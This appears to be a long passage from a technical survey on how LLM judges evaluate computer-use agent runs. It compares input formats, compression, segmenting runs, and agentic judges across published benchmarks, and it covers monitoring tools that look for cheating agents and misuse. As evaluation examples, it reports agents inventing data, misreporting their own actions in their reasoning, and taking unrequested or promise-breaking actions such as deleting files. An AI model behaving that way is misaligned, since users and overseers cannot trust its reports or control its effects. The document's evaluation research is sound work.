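Captions did as well as screenshots overall, but results differed by task. On VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on pictures, Pan and colleagues' judge recognized 63 of 79 successes from screenshots and 56 from captions. On WorkArena++, a set of longer office tasks, it recognized 16 of 52 from screenshots and 22 from captions. These counts are small, but the advantage of screenshots on VisualWebArena makes sense because a caption can easily omit the visual detail that a task depends on.

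Judges given the accessibility tree passed more of the successful runs than judges given the screenshot, at similar precision. Most of the gaps are only a few points, and two annotators who labeled the same runs agreed on 89.3% of them, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single gap.

Except for NNetNav's, these judges also read the agent's actions and reasoning, and the screenshot or tree covered only the last page, so their results don't show that text can replace images in general. Lù and colleagues tested how much that page mattered by giving GPT-4o mini different combinations of inputs.

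| Final page given to GPT-4o mini | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 78% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 81% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 83% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 82% |

The judge kept most of its performance without the final page, so comparing two ways to show that page can reveal only small differences.

Precision was lower with both inputs than with the screenshot alone. The published rates imply that the judge with both inputs passed about 10 more successful runs and 20 more failed ones, so it became more lenient. Lù and colleagues think the extra information distracted the judge, which is possible, but its balanced accuracy hardly changed. The result also comes from a single small model.

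The agent's reasoning, which helped these judges, could also mislead them. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this product was in the second row, and the judge accepted this. A picture of the product grid would have shown the mistake, but a list of products without their positions might not have.

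None of the substitutes made side effects easy to find. Experts marked possible side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5%. GPT-4o mini's precision on this question was between 6.5% and 7.2% with all four inputs, about the same as flagging runs at random. GPT-4o with the tree found 66 of the 72, but it flagged around 860 runs to do so.

### What newer judges do on these runs

All the judge models in that comparison date from 2024 or early 2025. Several later projects used the same runs, though usually with different prompts and more of the record.

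In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges every screenshot instead of only the last one. GPT-4o's precision rose from 68.1% to 72.1%, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 64.5% to 26.2%. Sun and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on too few long series of sharp screenshots. About 27% of the runs were successes, so Qwen's precision was no better than if it had passed runs at random, and almost any substitute for the full set of screenshots would be an improvement for a model like that.

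The newest test, in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), used no images. Judges got the steps, with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step, and up to 12,000 characters of the final accessibility tree. On 292 of the runs, the language models had 77% to 89% precision but 35% to 65% recall. Kev-4B, a small decision model, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall.

The language models in this test were much stricter than those of 2025. They may have rejected successful runs because the shortened text left out the proof of success, or because the cutoff for passing was too high. Someone would have to give the same models the screenshots to find out. Until then, the result suggests that a developer can use page text to pick clean training examples, but shouldn't use it to estimate an agent's success rate without adjusting the cutoff.

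Wan and colleagues report that SeekJudge's 9-billion-parameter model, which works from a text timeline and selected screenshots, balanced precision (74.2%) and recall (79.2%) better. They had fitted its scoring partly on these runs, but its F1 score fell by less than a point when they scored each run with a version fitted on other runs.

Some developers give the judge both screenshots and page text, despite the earlier finding about distraction. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) gets the final accessibility tree along with the first and last screenshots.

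### Describing what changed

A change description, which compares two screens, can record a deleted row that separate captions of those screens would probably miss.

*NNetNav* (2024) was an early system of this kind. Its agent explores websites without a task, and a language model describes each change to the page. A second model guesses an instruction that would fit the changes, and a third checks whether they fulfil it. Both work from the same descriptions, so the check can't detect errors in them.

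In the AgentRewardBench comparison, NNetNav's judge, which reads descriptions of changes, passed about twice as many failed runs as the judge with the final accessibility tree, although both used Llama 3.3. This doesn't prove that change descriptions are worse, because NNetNav's judge scores runs from 1 to 5 and passes a run at 4. Its descriptions also came from accessibility trees, so they couldn't include changes visible only in an image.

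Later systems use the screenshots to describe changes. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), an agent attempts each task several times and a judge chooses the best attempt by comparing *behavior narratives* that a vision model writes.

1. The model gets the action and the screenshots from before and after it. The system takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action, so that slow pages have time to load.
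2. If the agent clicked or dragged, the system marks the spot on the first screenshot. It also outlines the area around the pointer on the second screenshot and adds an enlarged copy of it.
3. The model writes down what changed. If the agent clicked the box in the staff directory, for instance, the enlarged copy would show whether a tick appeared.
4. The judge gets these facts in order, with the first and last screenshots of the run.

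The comparison with other inputs used 361 desktop tasks, each attempted ten times by an agent built on GPT-5 Mini. The agent succeeded in 49.8% of its attempts.

| What the judge compared | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Summary of the run in 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Behavior narratives | 60.2% |

The narratives did best, but the context limit restricted the screenshot judge to 50 screenshots, five from each of the ten attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that text is better than a complete set of images.

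The comparison with captions is fairer because both methods cover every step. The 3.4-point gap is small, about 12 tasks. It supports describing changes instead of single screens, though the enlarged images may account for some of the gain.

When Wan and colleagues removed the change descriptions from SeekJudge's timeline and left only the named actions, its F1 score for the verdict fell from 72.6 to 67.1. Sun and colleagues found that change descriptions can help even when judges read all the screenshots. They trained one judge to describe changes as well as give verdicts, and its precision on AgentRewardBench was 71.6%, compared with 69.1% for a version without that training.

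Narratives can misdescribe what happened in a run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the judge's choices among attempts by a GPT-5 agent and attributed 12 to real failures of their system. In 8 of these, the vision model had described a step incorrectly. In one run, the user wanted more vibrant colors in a photo, but the agent set the vibrance to −17.0, which makes them duller. The narrative gave the value as 17.0, and the judge couldn't tell from the text that the minus sign was missing. Enlarging the image did little to prevent errors like this.

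The other four failures involved agents that could also edit files with code. An agent that finished the task in one piece of code produced a short narrative. The judge preferred the long, convincing narrative of an agent that had finished the task but then undone the work by clicking around. A description of visible changes can make a busy run look better than an efficient one, so a developer should include the code and its output too.

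A stronger model for the descriptions helps, but a stronger judge may help more. In a test with attempts by a weaker agent, the chosen attempts solved 40.9% of tasks when Qwen3 both wrote the descriptions and acted as judge. Using GPT-5 only for the descriptions raised this to 44.7%, using it only as the judge raised it to 49.4%, and using it for both raised it to 51.5%.

### Shrinking and merging images

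A smaller image avoids the risk that a model will describe the screen incorrectly, but it may be too blurry to read. Halving the width and height of a 1920×1080 screenshot reduces it from 2,448 tokens to 612 under OpenAI's formula. In the staff directory, the second s in "Andersson" would then be 3 or 4 pixels wide. At 512 pixels across, the width AgentHorizon used for its direct judges, the letter would be about 2 pixels wide and the box 3 or 4.

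Merging four half-width frames into one 1920×1080 image uses 2,448 tokens, the same as sending the four small frames separately. Merging only reduces the number of images, so it helps with a provider's image limit but not with the token limit. The judge also has to keep track of the order of four similar screens placed side by side. There seems to be no published test of merging that keeps the resolution constant.

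The best evidence on resolution comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*. They trained judges that see only the user's instruction and a video with one frame per step, then tested them on 789 videos, about half of which showed successful runs. The smaller frames were 360 pixels high and the larger ones 720, with redundant parts removed to save memory.

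| Judge | Frames | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 360 pixels | 79.3% | 77.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 720 pixels, redundant parts removed | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 360 pixels | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 720 pixels, redundant parts removed | 84.7% | 87.7% |

Sharper frames mostly helped the judges recognize successes. The gains in accuracy are modest, and the smaller judge's gain could easily be due to chance. Because the resolution changed along with the removal, the table doesn't show how much the removal alone hurt performance. Measuring that would require testing a judge with complete 720-pixel frames.

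Small frames did far more harm to models without this training. Given every frame at 360 pixels, Qwen3-VL 8B judged only 48.5% to 63.5% of desktop videos correctly, depending on the prompt and the operating system. Given just the last screenshot at 720 pixels and a list of actions, it judged 55.0% to 68.0% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that judges need both the whole video and a way to compress it. But their own trained judge reached 81.5% with frames of the same small size, so the small frames must have contained much of the evidence, and the untrained model evidently had trouble using it.

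### Removing the repeated parts of a video

Song and colleagues compress a video by removing parts of it and keeping the rest sharp. A vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into a token. The method then uses two rules to select which tokens the judge gets.

The spatial rule removes large uniform areas, such as blank backgrounds. It links neighboring patches with similar content and removes any linked group of more than 40 patches.

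The temporal rule looks for parts that stay the same from one frame to the next. For each position i on the screen, it compares the token v in frame t with a reference r, the last token it kept at that position:

keep v(t, i) if sim(v(t, i), r(i)) ≤ 0.9999

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for tokens that point in the same direction. The rule keeps every token in the first frame, and each later token it keeps becomes the new reference. Because the threshold is so high, the rule removes only tokens that are almost identical to the reference. The judge gets a token only if both rules keep it.

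In the expenses example, the first frame shows five costs, in rows 4 to 8. When the agent deletes row 6, the costs in rows 7 and 8 move up one row, so the patches in rows 6 to 8 change and the temporal rule keeps them. But row 8 is now blank, so the spatial rule may remove it as background. The judge then gets no token for row 8, just as it would if the row hadn't changed. The encoder reads the frame before any patches are removed, so the neighboring tokens may still contain a hint that row 8 is now blank.

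The measurements are consistent with the spatial rule being riskier. With the smaller judge, accuracy was about 78% and recall 72.6% under the spatial rule alone, compared with 80.3% and 79.3% under the temporal rule alone, and 80.1% and 82.5% under both. Song and colleagues suggest that the spatial rule sometimes removes faint details that matter while keeping busy menus and pictures that don't.

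The trained 8-billion-parameter judge was more accurate overall than much larger general models, at 84.7% compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. But most of the failures in the test were recordings of successful work paired with the wrong instruction, and the judge had trained on failures of the same kind. On the 200 or so videos of real agents, where the failures were the agents' own, the judge and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.5%, and Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1%.

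Those videos covered only ten tasks, and the test used at most 100 frames from each. A 250-step run would lose three fifths of its frames before either rule applied, so a developer with runs that long would still have to choose which screenshots to keep.

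## Does it help to judge a run in parts and combine the results?

When a run is too long for one request, the judge can read the full record in parts, and a rule or another model can combine the partial results. In published tests, judges that work this way are usually better at finding where a run went wrong. There is much less evidence that they give better verdicts on whole runs, and the simplest rule for combining results can fail a third of runs with no fault.

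### Four ways to divide a run

| Design | What a request contains | What produces the result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | One step, sometimes with the steps before it | A rule that combines the verdicts | The judge lacks the context to recognize a fault |
| Segments in order | The next segment, with notes on the earlier ones | A final request that merges the partial results | A gap in the notes affects every later segment |
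| Tree of summaries | One segment, and later a group of summaries | A judge that reads the top summary | A detail disappears in one of the rounds of summarizing |
| Halving | The whole run, then the half with the mistake, then half of that | The last step left | One wrong choice discards the mistake |

Halving only works if the developer already knows that the run failed. Separate verdicts are the fastest design because all the requests can run at once. When segments are judged in order, each request has to wait for the one before it, and that delay was one reason Wang, Zhang and colleagues moved OSWorld-Pro's judge to a single request.

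*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) describes in detail a method for judging segments in order. Its system, STITCH, picks training examples from coding runs that are often too long for a judge's context window.

STITCH first has to decide where to cut. Its logs list each thought, tool call and result as a separate entry, so a careless cut could leave a command in one segment and its output in the next. The judge might then penalize the agent for a command that seems to have done nothing. STITCH therefore treats some points as safe, such as just after a tool result or when a new user message arrives. It ends each segment at

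the earlier of: the first safe point at least L_min entries after the last cut, or the last cut + L_max

Suppose the minimum is 20 entries, the maximum is 30, and the last cut came after entry 40. If entry 60 is a tool call and entry 61 is its result, the system cuts after 61. If it found no safe point by entry 70, it would cut there, even between a tool call and its result.

The judge then reads each segment B together with the notes m from the segment before it:

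(S_k, m_k) = judge(B_k, m_{k−1})

The judge divides the segment into subtasks, describes each one, and scores it from 1 to 10. These descriptions and scores make up S_k. It also writes new notes, m_k, for the next segment. At the end, a model receives the descriptions and scores from every segment and assesses whether the agent finished the task, followed a coherent strategy and avoided going in circles. That model doesn't read the original steps, so its assessment can miss anything the descriptions leave out.

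The CodeArts team tested STITCH only by training agents on the runs it selected. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 26.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after training on runs chosen by a simpler method, and 43.4% after training on STITCH's selection. Some of that gain may come from another part of the system, a statistical filter that first discards runs based on features such as the number of tool calls. The tests don't compare STITCH's assessments with those of a judge that reads the whole run in one request.

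### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Most direct comparisons of reading a run whole and reading it in parts use failed runs, and the judge's task is to locate the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the logs of failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-4o had to identify the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made that mistake.

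The judge used one of three methods: reading the whole log at once, going through the steps in order and stopping at the first one it considered a mistake, or repeatedly narrowing the log to one half. The table gives the results for Magentic-One.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within five steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 57.0% | 4.4% | 43.1% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 36.0% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 87,720 |
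| Halving | 44.0% | 6.9% | 36.2% | 34,659 |
| Whole log to choose the agent, then that agent's steps in order | 57.0% | 12.3% | not reported | 149,177 |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | not reported | none |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can name the right agent while picking the wrong step, so naming the agent is easier. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent and for finding the approximate location. Going step by step was better for finding the exact step (7.9% versus 4.4%), but the percentages imply only about 58 logs, so the difference is about two logs. None of the methods was accurate enough to be useful for finding the exact step.

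A judge that searches for a step by halving reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about twice the length of the log. If it picks the wrong half, it can't recover. A run of 128 steps takes seven choices, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time will find the step in only 21% of runs.

Stopping at the first flag has a similar weakness. If the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it will reach step 50 in only 37% of runs. This may be why the step-by-step method's accuracy fell most sharply as logs got longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy.

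Newer models do much better without any splitting. GPT-5 found the exact step 32.6% of the time on Magentic-One runs from the same collection. Barke and colleagues relabeled these runs using a slightly different definition of the decisive mistake, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the table, but the improvement is far larger than any difference between the methods.

### Checking the parts and still reading the whole

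AgentRx combines both kinds of reading by giving its judge the whole run and a list of steps that violated generated rules. Barke and colleagues have a model write these rules from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far. In one run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a rule checked this number by counting the options in the tool's output.

| Failed runs | Whole run only: exact step | Whole run and violations: exact step |
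|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, 39 runs | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Mixed collection from earlier research, 45 runs | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One, 44 runs | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Cloud outage agent, 42 runs | 80.2% | 81.7% |

The violations led to about five more correct answers on tau-bench and four more on the mixed collection. On the other two sets, the average gain was less than one correct answer. The outage runs had little room for improvement because half of them have three steps or fewer.

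These checks are also expensive. Even a cheaper version, which writes all the rules in one request, costs $0.18 a run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. LiteTrajEval later located more failures with a single request, although the measure used gave it an advantage.

A list of violations can draw the judge's attention to the wrong part of a run. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. The list highlighted a safety block at step 51, and the judge named that block as the cause of the failure. The block did happen, but it was a late consequence of the missing file.

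### Judging every step separately

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported advantage for splitting. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their framework judges each model call and tool call in a separate request, then adds some checks across the whole run, such as whether the agent kept repeating calls. They compared the framework with a single request on 148 runs in which annotators had marked 841 errors, using GPT-5.4 as the judge for both.

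| | Research runs: flags in the right place | Error types (F1) | Coding runs: flags in the right place | Error types (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one request | 29.2% | 0.434 | 7.0% | 0.504 |
| Framework | 82.3% | 0.547 | 86.0% | 0.698 |

The single-request figures exclude runs that exceeded the context window (6.0% of the research runs and 22.6% of the coding runs). The framework could judge all of these runs.

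On the coding runs, the framework locates errors 12 times as accurately as the judge that read the whole run, but its score for naming error types is only about 38% higher. So the whole-run judge often identified the type of error but attached it to the wrong place. Some of these may be copying mistakes, because a judge that reads everything has to reproduce the faulty call's identifier, a long string of random characters, while a program that sends one call at a time already has the identifier. Numbering the steps from 1 to 200 might close some of the gap, though Madvil and colleagues don't report trying this.

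The measure also counts only the errors that a method flagged, so a method that flags few errors can score well while missing many. The annotators were inconsistent too. When an agent repeatedly sent a malformed request to scroll down a page, they blamed the tool call in two steps and the model call in the next two, so a judge that understood the mistake could still lose credit.

In one of the runs, the agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video, failed, and invented the numbers. Checks of single calls caught the malformed scrolling requests but missed the poor search and the wasted repetition, while checks across the run did the opposite. Both kinds of check caught the invented numbers, but a single-call judge that gave the final answer 2 out of 5 also wrote that the answer "correctly represents" the measurements. That judge may have been unable to tell that the numbers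 had no source.

### How much context does each part need?

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the effect of context more directly. Its system maps which steps depend on which. For each step, it gives the judge the outputs of the steps that fed into that one, but leaves out the judge's earlier scores so that they don't influence the new one. GPT-4o judged 150 runs by business agents, in which people had marked 195 failing steps.

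| What the judge reads | Failing steps it flags | Sound steps it flags | Root causes it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 41% | 8% | not applicable |
| Each step, without the links | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| Each step, with the outputs it depends on | 89% | 7% | 72% |

Including the earlier outputs improved every measure. The share of failing steps found rose by 15 percentage points for runs of up to three steps and by 28 for runs of six or more. The links between steps also matter because 63% of the failing steps went wrong as a result of an earlier mistake, and without the links, a list of failing steps can make one mistake look like several. To find the root cause, the system traces a failing step back to the lowest-scoring step that fed into it, if that step also failed.

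No judge in the experiment read a whole run in one request, so the results don't show that splitting a run works better than reading it whole. The runs averaged only four to six steps, so that comparison would have taken little compute.

A judge that sees all the earlier steps still doesn't know what happens next. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judges assess each step using only what the agent knew at that point. People who could see the full run agreed with about 88% of the strongest judge's flags, and with its reasoning in about 65% of cases. In one flag they rejected, the judge had objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step. The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so these figures don't show how many mistakes the judges missed.

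### Small error rates add up

To get a single verdict, the simplest rule is to fail the run if any part fails. Madvil and colleagues use this rule by default. Suppose a run without faults has n segments, and the judge has a probability p of raising a false alarm on each one, independently of the others. Then

share of clean runs that fail = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one flagged segment fails the whole run and errors are independent, a judge with a 2% chance of a false alarm per segment fails about 33% of clean 20-segment runs (1 − 0.98^20). At the same error rate per step, judging every step fails 67% of clean runs with 55 steps, the OSWorld-Pro average, and over 99% of those with 250 steps. To fail only 5% of clean 20-segment runs, the judge could raise a false alarm on only about one segment in 390.

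In the AgentEval figures, the judge flags 7% of sound steps, which would fail 35% of clean six-step runs if these errors were independent. The actual share may be lower because false alarms could be concentrated in a few runs, for example when an agent's unusual writing style confuses the judge. Accuracy on single segments isn't enough to determine this share, but a developer can measure it by running the complete system on clean runs of realistic length.

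Requiring more alarms before failing a run keeps more good runs from being failed by mistake, but it also lets more faulty runs pass. The next table assumes 20 segments and the same 2% false alarm rate. Each faulty run has a fault in one segment, which the judge has a 90% chance of noticing.

| Rule for failing the run | Clean runs that fail | Faulty runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any segment raises an alarm | 33% | 93% |
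| At least two segments raise an alarm | 6% | 29% |
| Most segments raise an alarm | Almost none | Almost none |
| A second check confirms at least one alarm | 4% | 82% |

A majority vote makes sense when every segment has evidence on the same question, such as whether the agent writes in the user's language. It fails to catch a single deleted file, because only one segment shows the deletion. Averaging scores has the same weakness, since nineteen segments with a 9 and one with a 1 average 8.6. Taking the lowest score keeps the bad segment visible, but it makes long runs look worse than short ones, because the judge has more chances to score a segment too harshly.

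The second check in the last row rejects 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. The same model with the same prompt probably won't reach those rates. In Mohammadi's tests, one model's repeated judgments mostly had the same misses. A different model might do better, and so might a model that also reads the steps around the alarm.

A judge that flags only real errors can still give the wrong verdict under the "any part" rule, because agents correct their own mistakes. An agent that mistypes a formula and fixes it in the next step has made a real error in a successful run. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that under their rule a trivial formatting slip can fail a long run. Their software can instead fail a run only when a certain share of its parts fail, or ignore some kinds of errors, but neither option accounts for whether the error affected the result.

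A model that reads all the partial results can take this into account. If a wrong formula appears in one segment's report and its correction appears in the next, the model can pass the run. It may also dismiss a real problem that a report flagged, and there seems to be no published test of how often that happens on agent runs.

### Faults that no single part contains

Suppose an agent is moving a company's files to a new storage service, and the developer has divided the run into 16 segments. In segment 2, the agent promises the user that it won't delete the old copies until the user has checked the new ones. In segment 12, it deletes the old copies to free up space. The promise is sensible, and the deletion looks like ordinary cleanup, so separate judges could reasonably pass both segments. If no judge raises an alarm, no rule for counting alarms can catch the broken promise.

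A judge can catch the fault only if its input includes both the promise and the deletion. The more times a model rewrites these details, the less likely it is that both will remain. The figures below assume that each rewrite has an independent 90% chance of keeping a given detail.

| Design | What has to survive | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One final request with all 16 segment summaries | Both details, through one summary each | 81% |
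| Tree that merges two summaries at a time | Both details, through four rounds each | 43% |
| Notes that the judge rewrites after every segment | The promise, through ten updates | 35% |

A wide, shallow tree is therefore safer than a deep one, as long as the summaries fit in one request. For notes, a program can prevent much of the loss by copying the user's instructions and the agent's promises word for word into each request.

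Cuts can also separate two screenshots that the judge needs to compare. In the expenses example, the screenshot with five rows might end one segment and the one with four rows might begin the next. Repeating the last screenshot of each segment at the start of the next would keep the pair together and add about 2,400 tokens.

### What current tools do

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for examining agent logs. METR, an organization that tests AI models, runs Scout on its own evaluations to look for cheating agents and broken test environments, as described in its *Running Scout Scans*. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, Scout splits a log that is too long into segments that fill up to 80% of the judge's available context. The judge answers the same question about each segment, without notes from the other segments.

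Scout then combines the answers according to their type. By default, it averages numbers, takes the most common label, and has a model merge written answers. For a yes-or-no question, the result is "yes" if any segment's answer was "yes". That suits a question like "Did the agent do anything harmful?", although a false alarm in one segment is enough to make the result "yes".

The same default is risky for questions about success. One example in the documentation asks whether the agent completed the overall task. If the log needed several segments, a single "yes" would pass the run, even if it came from a segment where the agent announced success too soon. Asking whether the agent failed is also risky, because the task is still unfinished at the end of almost every early segment. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains how developers can write a different rule. For a verdict on the whole task,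 a model that reads all the partial answers is probably the better choice.

The user's instruction usually comes at the start of a log, so later segments won't contain it unless the developer adds it to the question. Scout also leaves out system messages by default, and these may contain the rules the agent had to follow.

Scout numbers messages continuously across segments, so a partial answer can cite the original message. Citations are harder to preserve when models summarize summaries. In Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, a model can read individual transcripts and a later step can read the results. But according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, each step can cite only what is in its own prompt, not the items that earlier steps cited. To check a claim in the final report, a reader has to trace it back through the intermediate results.

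Anthropic has used a two-level tree to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model reduces each interaction, which can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. This can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, thousands of requests to click a button on a website could be advertising fraud, even if any one of them could be part of an ordinary software test.

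Staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These are good results for a model from 2024, but the summaries only had to convey the user's intent and any real-world outcomes, and a judge that has to notice one wrong digit needs much more detail.

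The top-level reports are harder to check. Reviewers read a report first, and if it suggested a violation, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This works well for catching false alarms, but it is less likely to reveal harm that the summaries left out, because reviewers don't open the originals when a report looks harmless.

None of these tools' documentation compares judging a run in segments with judging the same run in a single request. Scout makes that test fairly easy because a developer can set the context window smaller than the model's actual one. The developer can then take a run that fits in one request and judge it once whole and once in 20 segments, using the same model and question. Repeating this on pairs of clean and faulty runs would show whether splitting a run catches more additional faults than it adds false alarms.

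## Does it help to let the judge search the record itself?

In the methods so far, a rule or another model decides what the judge reads. The developer can instead save the run as files and let an agentic judge choose which parts to read before giving a verdict. On the hard runs in AgentHorizon, this setup raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, by 7.

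### How a judge searches a run

Lù and colleagues ran their agentic judges in coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. The prompt gave the location of the run's files but not their contents. Each judge then worked in three stages.

1. It opened a text file with the user's instruction and the list of actions, each with a link to its screenshot.
2. It opened screenshots where the text was unclear. The prompt asked for at least one.
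3. It returned "success" or "failure" with a short reason, a confidence level and, for failures, the type of mistake.

In the expenses example, if nothing in the log points to the deleted row and the judge opens only the last screenshot, it misses the evidence even though the evidence is in the record. The limit on what any judge can learn from a compressed view therefore still applies when the judge chooses the view itself.

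Researchers at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university, introduced the approach in 2024 in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. Their judge checked the work of three coding agents on 55 small AI projects with 365 requirements in total. The judge first mapped the project's files and their dependencies. Separate parts of it then located the file a requirement referred to, read it, searched the code, retrieved relevant passages from the long log, and decided whether the agent had met the requirement.

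This judge agreed with the consensus of three people about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a judge without the tools. The 70% is a weak baseline. For the two better agents, people marked only about 29% of requirements as met once they took prerequisites into account, so always answering "not met" would have matched them about 71% of the time. The judge could also open the finished code, so its advantage may come partly from inspecting that code.

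### Results on AgentHorizon

AgentHorizon tests judges on much longer runs. Its 166 hours of recordings give 523 successes and 850 failures. The failures come from swapping closely related instructions, as with the pentagon drawn in place of a triangle. Reviewers dropped another 327 candidate successes because they couldn't settle their doubts, which suggests that people find these runs hard to judge too.

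The table covers the 528 hardest items. It gives the percentage of successes and of failures that each judge got right, and the balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Direct: successes | Direct: failures | Direct: balanced | With tools: successes | With tools: failures | With tools: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
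| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9 | 47.2 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 31.9 | 46.8 |

Each balanced accuracy has a margin of error of three to four points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score is effectively unchanged. GPT-5.5 improved on both successes and failures. Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested both ways, it was the only one that did better with tools on both the hard items and the 683 easier ones.

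Several other judges mainly became stricter. With tools, GPT-5.4 mini caught many more failures but also rejected a third of the good runs. Qwen 3.6 27B rejected a quarter of the good runs, compared with 6% as a direct judge. In one good run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly objected that a copy of a code project was in a different folder from the one the user named.

How Lù and colleagues chose the hard items may exaggerate Qwen's decline. They had three open models judge every item eight times with tools, and counted an item as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. One of the three was an older Qwen model, so the hard set probably contains many items that Qwen models misjudge when they search. But Qwen 3.6 27B also did slightly worse with tools on the easier items (93.6% versus 96.0%), where the selection should have favored judging with tools.

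GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from April 2026. There seem to be no published AgentHorizon results yet for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Is searching the cause?

The direct judges worked from shrunken screenshots, which Lù and colleagues also merged four to an image for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agentic judges opened the saved screenshots one at a time, so GPT-5.5's gain could come from sharper images. It improved most on successes, where sharper frames also helped most in the video experiments by Song and colleagues. But image quality can't explain all the results, because Gemini gained nothing from tools and Qwen did better with the small merged frames.

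The judge's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. With the same prompt and files, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. Missing or malformed verdicts counted as errors, so a low score may be partly due to the model's trouble operating the harness.

The next table shows how much the judges read. The last column gives the share of side-effect failures that the judge both rejected and labeled as side effects.

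| Judge | Tool calls per run | Images opened | Input tokens | Cost per run | Side effects rejected and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6 | 11.9 | 513,556 | $0.40 | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.2 | 30.2 | 1,393,271 | $0.62 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 554,387 | $0.66 | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 8.1 | 6.0 | 243,440 | self-hosted | 5.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3 | 1.0 | 101,528 | self-hosted | 0% |

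GPT-5.5 opened about a tenth of the screenshots in a typical run. It still used more input tokens than the roughly 317,000 that the median run would take with every screenshot at full size, probably because Codex sent the conversation again after each tool call. The bill came to less than a dollar per million input tokens, so the provider probably charged a reduced rate for most of the repeated text.

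Gemma 4 31B opened one image per run, the minimum the prompt asked for, so its poor score more likely reflects a lack of searching than a problem with searching itself. Opening more images isn't enough on its own, since Gemini opened more than twice as many as GPT-5.5 and was less accurate.

The side-effect figures understate how often judges rejected these runs, because a judge that rejected a run but called the problem a misunderstanding got no credit. Of the 301 hard failures, 107 were side effects, and GPT-5.5 passed only about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected about 77 of the 107, or 72%. It may have rejected some of them for another reason, because a recording made for a different instruction can differ from the request in several ways.

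Judges do miss side effects. In one 195-step recording, the person published changelog entries that nobody had asked for, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run. Lù and colleagues report how many screenshots the judges opened but not whether they opened the decisive one. A developer can check this in the judge's log. A judge that never opened the decisive step needs better directions for searching, while one that opened it and still passed the run overlooked the evidence.

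### How far does the action log get a judge?

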